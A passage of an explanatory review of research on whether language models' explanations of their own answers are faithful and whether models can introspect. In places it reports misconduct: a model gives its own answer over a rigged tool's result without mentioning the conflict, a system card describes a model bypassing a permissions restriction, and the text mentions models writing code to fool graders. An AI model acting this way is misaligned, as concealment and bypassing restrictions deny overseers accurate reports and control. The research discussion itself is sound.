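Drawing and checking a graph for every answer takes a lot of work. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's explanation and checks whether what the explanation mentions is present in the activations. One example asks which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate fact is that Ingmar Bergman directed the film.

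The model answers first and then explains. Another language model picks out the name the explanation gives for the director. The researchers examine the hidden states (the activations at a given word and stage of the computation) at the end of the film's title, where earlier research found that models work out this kind of fact. To do this they use Patchscopes, a method that gets a language model to describe a hidden state in words. They count the explanation as faithful if the director's name appears in at least one of these descriptions.

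| Model | Correct answers | Faithful explanations of correct answers | Faithful explanations of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Bhan and colleagues conclude that models explain correct answers more faithfully than incorrect ones. This holds for three of the four models, but the smallest explains its incorrect answers more faithfully.

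Even when the models answered correctly, the right intermediate fact appeared in their hidden states only 48 to 65% of the time. The models may sometimes have taken a shortcut, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden, or Patchscopes may have missed a fact that was there. The explanations contained the fact more often than the hidden states did (77.8% against 64.9% for the largest Gemma model), as one would expect if models sometimes identify the director only when generating an explanation.

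Finding Bergman in the hidden states doesn't show that the model used him to reach Sweden, because this test only reads the activations. For a second set of tasks, sorting news articles and legal documents into categories, Bhan and colleagues altered them too. They averaged the activations for texts that contain a concept, such as business, and for texts that don't. The difference between the two averages is a direction that stands for the concept. They then removed it gradually:

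new activation = old activation − λ × direction

If a concept mattered to the original answer, the probability of that answer should change as λ rises from 0 to 1. An explanation's score is the fraction of the concepts it mentions that have this effect, so an explanation that mentions four concepts, three of which have the effect, scores 0.75.

Average scores for correct answers ranged from 53.0% to 96.0%, and larger models did not reliably do better. On news articles, the mid-sized Gemma model scored 96.0% and the largest 74.0%. The score doesn't penalise omissions, so an explanation can get full marks even if it leaves out the concept that mattered most.

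Bhan and colleagues also trained probes to detect unfaithful explanations from the model's activations after it has written the explanation. The probes' F1 scores, which combine the share of unfaithful explanations a probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct, ranged from 61.1% to 74.5%. Running a probe takes less compute than running the full test, but the probe is trained on the test's results, including any mistakes.

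The researchers then steered the model by pushing its activations in the direction the probes associate with faithfulness. This made 9 to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful on the two-step questions. In one case, steering changed the linguist named in the explanation from Morris Halle to Noam Chomsky, whose name had appeared in the hidden states.

### Tools that put activations into words

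NeuroFaith can only check an explanation the model has given. Other tools can give a researcher some idea of what the activations represent without one.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features from a large fixed set. It outputs a list of the active features, usually with short labels that a language model generated from texts where each feature is active. For the neurologist agent, the list might contain "streptococcus" and "medical scepticism" (both labels are invented). An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher could ask it which illness the agent was considering and get an answer in ordinary prose.

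Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders produce complex outputs that need interpreting. A natural-language autoencoder instead describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first describes an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They measured success as

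fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a guess no better than the average scores 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account. A user who saw only the reply would probably have assumed the answer came from the tool.

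The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring words. They could test this only for claims about the text, since nobody can check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

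Researchers can sometimes test such a claim by changing the activations. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the tool's description of an activation at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, and when it did, the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

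### Finding unexpected behaviour and its causes

These examples are encouraging, but the researchers chose them. A fairer test is whether the tools help someone predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt, the standard that Mayne and colleagues applied to self-explanations. Researchers need many examples of behaviour with known causes to run this test, and planted hints cover only one kind of cause.

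*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system for finding more varied examples. CHIVE runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question that another model uses to count how often the behaviour occurs.

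The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate changes. A separate step uses a language model to score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system discards explanations with weak support. An investigation with Opus costs about one or two dollars.

For example, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first value, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 was wrong. Deleting the rest of the code made no real difference, and the names "upper"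 and "lower" still produced errors 57% of the time. Gemma seems to have relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

CHIVE can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*. The reason given in one reasoning trace was that the show had been a big hit, but it was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame may still have helped, but its position on the list mattered more, and the trace didn't mention it.

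Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the investigator's explanations, which may be wrong. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true only if the rate changed by at least 50 points, and as false only if it changed by at most 15, to avoid borderline cases. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying. The researchers also removed most claims with vague causes, results that didn't replicate or edits that changed several things at once.

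### Reading the activations did not help

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. It did this once with only the transcript, and once with each of the three tools, which it could consult up to five times. It wasn't allowed to change the prompt or the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives their AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance:

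| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

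The predictors did use the interpretability tools, and in one case this made a prediction worse. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. With only the transcript, the predictor gave a probability of 0.56 that changing this default would change Gemma's behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 0.32. But changing the default did stop Gemma from looking up xqc.

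The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Only three of the 479 true claims about Gemma had a description that did. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript improved its AUROC by only 0.001, because most of what they suggested was already available to the predictor.

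The tools had done better in earlier tests on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word. In those tests, a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt stands out. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is often one of many things in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which.

The tools might still be used to suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by giving two older Claude models descriptions of the behaviour in four published case studies of natural-language autoencoders, without revealing the causes. Each model made ten attempts per case, and the published cause was among its first three guesses in at least six of them. For the rigged code tool, it was the first guess every time. Unlike these guesses, however, the autoencoder's output did provide some evidence for the cause.

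### What a reading shows about a belief

Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The blog post that accompanies the CHIVE paper, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), discusses one system card's claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The model got around a restriction and supposedly thought this was acceptable.

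As Karvonen and colleagues point out, evidence that a model thought bypassing a restriction was legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the restriction had it thought doing so was wrong. The tool may have found a representation of legitimacy that had no effect on what the model did. Researchers also often take these readings after the model has acted, when a representation of deception may reflect what the model has already done rather than an intention to deceive. In the case of the rigged code tool, references to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

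Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They would prefer to test such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, although it is often hard to change only the supposed cause. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

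The paper gives several reasons why its negative result may not apply to harder cases. Most of the behaviour it found was simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make that representation easier for a tool to detect. Researchers can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average one. Detecting that a model represents concealment, or the possibility that it is being tested, can be useful even if nobody knows whether this affected its behaviour.

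These are reasonable points, but nobody has shown that the tools do better in such cases, where their answers are also harder to check. The researchers acknowledge that failing on simple behaviour with checkable causes isn't a good sign. It is also unclear how well any tool could have done, because some of the results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The information might be in the activations in a form that current tools miss, or finding it might require analysing the weights or circuits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded experiments that alter activations, such as replacing Texas with California, so the negative result doesn't apply to those.

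For the neurologist agent, a tool might report both "neurologist" and "correlation is not causation". Both are already in the transcript, and the report wouldn't show which one made the agent sceptical. With access to GPT-4o's activations, a researcher could weaken each representation in turn and see whether the agent became less sceptical.

### Training a model on the results

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They fine-tuned two models to read one of their own transcripts and predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Opus ran the investigations for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its improvement couldn't come from learning a stronger model's findings. Both models' predictions improved substantially on new investigations, coming within 0.03 AUROC of those Opus 4.8 made from the same transcripts.

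The training also improved predictions about planted hints, although it hadn't included any. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. Afterwards, when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral question, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. For exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still raised many false alarms. By contrast, Qwen3.5-397B predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, even after training.

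A prediction about a given edit isn't very useful by itself, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. It would be more useful if the model could state a reason that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to do this. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at telling whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68%, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong.

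The models that learned to predict their own behaviour may not have learned to examine themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B that Qwen had been trained on, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The result was the same when they reversed the roles.

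## Whether a model has access to its own reasons

If Llama can learn to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen can, then Qwen's predictions don't show that it knows anything about itself that Llama doesn't. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, goes further and argues that a model has no access at all to the process behind its answers. His argument runs roughly like this:

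1. An explanation of an output has to reflect the process that produced the output.
2. When someone asks a model to explain its answer, the model runs again and predicts more text, just as it did when it answered.
3. This later run has no access to information about the process behind the answer.
4. So the text it produces is not an explanation.

Sarkar calls a model's explanation of its own output an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to explain. He thinks the term still applies when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. The request may change the answer, but the model still produces the explanation by predicting text.

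Sarkar's main example of the harm involves New York lawyers who filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they tried to check the cases with ChatGPT, it answered that they were real and could be found in legal databases. This shows that a model's answers about its own accuracy can be unreliable, but it isn't quite a failed explanation, because the answers he quotes are about whether the cases exist, not how ChatGPT came up with them.

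Few people dispute that a model has to run again to explain a belief. It is less clear that the explanation must describe the process that produced the belief, or that the later run has no access to that process.

### What an explanation has to describe

Sarkar expects a true explanation to refer to things like the training data, weights or activations, and gives LIME and SHAP as classic examples. But LIME doesn't use weights or activations. It alters the input many times and records how the output changes, to find which parts of the input mattered. If the neurologist agent wrote that it was sceptical because its prompt described it as a neurologist, it would also be saying which part of its input mattered, and it could be right. Sarkar could reply that LIME bases its result on tests of the model and the agent doesn't. That is a fair reply, but then whether the agent's statement counts as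 an explanation depends on whether the agent has access to what influenced it.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects Sarkar's kind of standard altogether. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a list of activations. A model can give such reasons, and Choi counts them as correct if they fit their subject. He adds that people don't report what their neurons did either.

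Sarkar concedes that people's explanations of their behaviour rarely mention psychological or neural mechanisms and still work well enough in everyday life. He also thinks exoplanations can be useful if a chatbot presents them as arguments for and against its answer, with a warning that it can't explain its own behaviour.

Choi is right that most people don't want a list of activations, but his standard is too easy to meet. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would meet it, because the claim was consistent with the rules of arithmetic, even though the researchers found no sign that the model had added that way.

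An explanation doesn't have to describe the mechanism, but it does have to identify something that influenced the answer. For example, "Dallas is in Texas" doesn't mention activations, but it identifies a step the model seems to have used to reach the answer "Austin". Most people who ask a model for its reasons presumably want this kind of explanation, and the model can give one reliably only if it has some access to what influenced its answer.

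### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people have much access to their own reasons either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it when told that position might have mattered.

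In other studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked outsiders to guess what would influence people in a certain situation. The guesses resembled the reasons those people gave for their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what causes what, so people get their reasons right mainly when the true cause is also plausible. Something similar may apply to language models, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were only slightly more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's explanations.

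In a 1978 critique of the studies, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that the researchers found these influences by comparing many people, whereas each participant knew only their own case. A shopper who sees the stockings once, in one order, can't know what she would have picked in another. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to during a task, and that many errors arise because researchers ask too late or about things participants never attended to. Much later, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that position may have worked indirectly. If a shopper goes from left to right and prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse, she may be right that she chose the last pair for its apparent quality, even though she doesn't know why it had an advantage.

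People may know some of their reasons without knowing how their brains work, and the same could be true of models. People also make mistakes about their reasons, but that is no evidence that models' explanations are accurate. A model learns to explain itself partly by imitating people's explanations, which may have been wrong.

### What the later run can read

Sarkar argues that if information about the process isn't accessible to the later run, the explanation can't reflect it. He doesn't show that the information is inaccessible, and the way these models work suggests that some of it is accessible.

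Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each new word, a transformer's layers can draw on activations computed at earlier words in the conversation. The software usually stores these activations, but if it deleted them, the model could compute practically the same ones again from the same text. When the neurologist agent explains its verdict, it can therefore draw on many of the activations that led to the verdict.

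A model has limited access to its earlier activations. Each layer can use only those that were available at its own depth, so a result computed in a late layer reaches only the late layers of the next run, which leaves few layers to process it. The last layer's output affects later words only through the word the program picked.

Experiments show that models sometimes use earlier activations when they report on themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's answer, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations just before the answer. This time, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model must have also relied on the earlier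 activations.

In the other experiment, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the researchers told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and began its reply for it with a claim that it had detected one. They added a representation of a concept, such as lightning, to the model's activations only at the words of the user's message. In most trials, the model named that concept at the relevant point in its reply. It didn't mention lightning earlier, so the researchers hadn't simply made it more likely to say the word throughout.

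Sarkar's claim is therefore wrong as a general rule. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that even when a model has access to its activations, nothing guarantees that the computation behind its explanation involves the representation that drove its answer. The model could make up a plausible story from the answer alone, and the transcript doesn't show whether it did. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the model may have ignored the hint when producing the explanation, or the hint may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it.

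The bread experiment also shows that access can mislead. The model accepted a word it hadn't chosen after its activations were altered to match that word. Something similar happens in studies of choice blindness, in which experimenters ask people to choose between two photographs and then secretly hand them the one they rejected. Many don't notice the swap and go on to explain why they prefer that photograph.

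Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, raise a related problem. Anyone can give one model's conversation to another, which will carry on as if it had written the earlier replies. If someone gave the neurologist agent's transcript to Gemini and asked why it doubted the infection hypothesis, Gemini would probably produce a good explanation. GPT-4o's explanation would be worth more than Gemini's only if it drew on something Gemini doesn't have.

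### The thermometer problem

Comșa and Shanahan propose calling a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan's first example does not meet the definition of introspection. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps and ended by claiming that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Some of the other steps could loosely correspond to something in the model, such as activations that represent the features of elephants. But they think by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

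Their second example is about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each word. The program divides the model's score for each word by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

P(word) ∝ exp(score / T)

At a temperature of 0.5, a word that scores 1 point higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen, but at 1.5 it is only about twice as likely. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count both reports as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature influenced the answers through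 the sentences. They don't claim that such answers are usually right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a state can cause an accurate report of itself without the report being introspective. In their example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person correctly says that they have a fever. Their body temperature caused the report through the thermometer reading, but most people wouldn't call this introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

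Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. On their definition, an AI system introspects if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with any available method that uses the same amount of computation or less. This fits the practical reason for caring about introspection, which is that a model's reports might save us the trouble of examining it. But it also implies, oddly, that if someone invented an accurate way to read a certain state from a model's activations with very little computation, the model would stop introspecting on that state even though nothing about the model had changed.

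Their first experiment tested whether models judge their temperature from the style of the sentence they wrote. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran every prompt three times at each temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

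The second experiment compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. The sentences were written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than each other's, and accuracy was not above chance in any condition.

These results count against the temperature example on either definition, because both require accurate reports and these were right no more often than chance. But temperature is an odd test of privileged access, because the program applies it after the model has computed its scores. It therefore affects the model's activations only through the words that the program picks. A model could have excellent access to its own activations and still have no better evidence of its temperature than anyone who reads its output.

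The two requirements are clearer when treated separately. A model introspects when its self-report is accurate and is caused by the state it describes. It has privileged access when it can accurately report something about itself that an outside observer couldn't infer from the same behavioural data. Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires that the causal link not run through words the model has already written. This rules out the thermometer without comparing the model to an outside observer.

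### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, and compared how well the two predicted that behaviour in new situations.

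| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The other model had the same behavioural data, so the difference suggests that models have information about themselves that isn't in the data. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning and found that its predictions tended to shift to match.

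They suggest that the models might simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its reply, a model could work out the reply internally and then look at the second character. This would explain why the models failed on several questions about long replies, which they couldn't work out in a single pass.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no such advantage. The study tested 21 open-weight models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can measure a model's knowledge directly. For example, a model that gives "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table" has learned something about English grammar. The researchers compared these probabilities with the answers the models gave when asked about the sentences.

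A model's answers about grammar can agree with its own probabilities even if it doesn't consult them, because models that have learned good English tend to agree with each other. Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the answers correlate at 0.70 with the model's own probabilities and at 0.69 with the other model's. The answers would then reflect a good deal of grammatical knowledge but give almost no evidence that the model consulted its own probabilities. The researchers concluded that a model's answers about language aren't a reliable guide to its own linguistic knowledge.

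This conflicts with Binder and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. If Llama predicts its answers by working out what it would say, it will do better than GPT-4o, but a near-copy of Llama might do just as well by working out its own answer. The advantage would then come from being similar to the model being predicted. Song, Hu and Mahowald's comparison removes that advantage, but Binder and colleagues' doesn't. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to predict themselves, which could have created an ability that ordinary models lack.

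### Noticing an implanted concept

Neither study examined activations, so neither could show which internal state a self-report came from. Lindsey addressed this by inserting a known state into Claude's activations. He recorded the activations just before Claude replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of "dust", and did the same for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it noticed anything, and added the representation while it responded.

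He tried this with 50 words and several Claude models. Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the word. If the word came first, the model could have inferred the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

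The 20% figure is optimistic because it comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best. The model usually detected nothing when the injection was too weak and often wrote nonsense when it was too strong. Sometimes the concept influenced the reply without the model detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

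Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say "yes" by asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The injections didn't produce more affirmative answers. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought about dust is the easiest way to do so. To give it another way, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

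The experiment shows that some self-reports depend on the states they describe, but the model had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Only the detection and the name of the concept are known to be accurate. The model may have made up other details, such as its descriptions of thoughts as "artificially placed" or like a light switching on in a dark room.

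### Concepts that a model can put into words

Models might be able to report some of their internal states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried to identify the reportable ones in Claude models. They looked for patterns of activation that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. A single text could give a misleading answer, because a pattern may lead to a word only in that context. They therefore averaged the effect over a thousand texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the method is

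word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, J is the average effect of activations at that layer on the final layer, and W turns the final layer's activations into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations make the model more likely to output.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" scored highly before the model answered. Replacing the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby made it answer "rugby". This isn't very surprising, since the researchers had chosen the patterns for their effect on what the model says. But that choice didn't guarantee that so much of a concept's representation would be irrelevant to reports. The reportable patterns typically made up only 6 to 7% of the representation (measured by variance), but swapping that part put the new concept among the model's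 five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the rest was swapped.

The same patterns also affected the model's reasoning. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with that for "ant", it answered "6", although neither word appeared in the prompt. On 50 questions that, like this one, have an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

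Other processing didn't depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked which language a Spanish passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

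This could lead a model to give an explanation that is true but unfaithful. Suppose someone asks the model why it continued in Spanish, and it replies that the passage was in Spanish. The reply is true, and it probably depends on the reportable pattern for "Spanish". But changing that pattern doesn't change the language the model writes in, so the explanation would come from a different state than the one that produced the behaviour.

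Asking the question can also create the state that the model reports. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a certain width. It broke its lines at about the right place, but no character count appeared among its reportable patterns. When the researchers asked how long a line was, a count did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties among these patterns with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines. If asked why it broke a line there, the model might have cited a count that became reportable only because of the question.

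The method only finds concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a reason that takes a phrase to express, such as "correlation is not causation".

### From knowing a state to knowing a reason

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge, none of which is knowledge of why the model holds a belief. A model may have no special insight into its grammar or its sampling temperature, yet sometimes detect a concept in its activations or predict the second character of its next reply.

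Suppose the neurologist agent could report that "neurologist" and "antibody" were both active while it assessed the child, and could predict that it would doubt an infection in the next patient. It still couldn't identify whether its role or the missing antibody had made it sceptical. It would need information about how its verdict would have changed without the role, or with the antibody present.

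Binder and colleagues asked models whether a hint or a follow-up question would influence their answers. On this task, the models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Similarly, in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, Llama predicted the effect of edits on Qwen as well as Qwen did. Models may lack an advantage here because the task is harder than predicting a reply. A model that simulates itself would have to work out its answer both with and without the hint, then compare the two.

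A model is more likely to be able to report its reasons when it reaches its answer through a step that it can put into words. If someone asks why the animal has eight legs and the model replies that it is a spider, the explanation may well draw on the same representation that produced the answer. If the agent doubted the infection because an antibody was missing, it might also be able to report that reason. But if it had learned in training to match neurologists' responses to such cases without any intermediate step, the cause of its verdict might never take a form that it could report.

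A researcher with access to GPT-4o's activations could try to find out which is the case by replacing the representation of "neurologist" with that of "rheumatologist", then asking for a new verdict and explanation. If both changed, the role would have influenced the verdict as well as the explanation. If only the explanation changed, the agent would be citing something it can report but that did not affect its verdict, as in the Spanish example.

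Even an accurate report of this kind would cover only one verdict, whereas a belief shows in many answers and decisions. To explain the belief, the agent would have to know that the same consideration also influences its treatment advice and the bets it would accept. GPT-4o's activations also contain no record of which training texts made it doubt PANDAS, so it can only guess, as could anyone who has read the same journals.

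## Training a model to report what influenced it

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for correctly identifying what influences its answers, but developers can measure those influences and fine-tune the model to report them.

Suppose a model answers an exam question with A when the prompt contains a hint suggesting A, and with B when it doesn't. The researchers ask it how its answer would change without the hint, and train it to say the answer would change to B. If it had answered A both times, they would train it to say the answer would stay the same. Nobody has to judge which explanation sounds right, as people did when they wrote the explanations in e-SNLI. Karvonen and colleagues used the same method when they trained models on the results of CHIVE's experiments.

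The main worry is that the model learns to imitate accurate reports without using any information about itself. For example, it might learn that hints usually change answers to obscure questions and rarely change answers to easy ones. Its reports would then often be right, but so would those of any other model that had learned the same rule.

The training labels can also go out of date. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may change how the model responds to hints. If it does, a model that learned its labels perfectly would describe how it responded to hints before fine-tuning.

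### Preferences that a model can't guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The agent always chose the option with the higher score:

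score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Each x is an attribute's value on a common scale, and each w is that attribute's weight. In an invented example with two attributes, Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −60 and ceiling height a weight of 80. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.3 scores −54 + 24 = −30, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.2 scores −24 + 16 = −8. Macbeth chooses the second condo, which is smaller and has lower ceilings.

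The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and inferred from these the weights the models were using. They asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models couldn't look back at their choices to find the answer.

The reported weights correlated with the weights the models were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

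Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. According to the paper, this training also improved reports about preferences that the models had before any fine-tuning.

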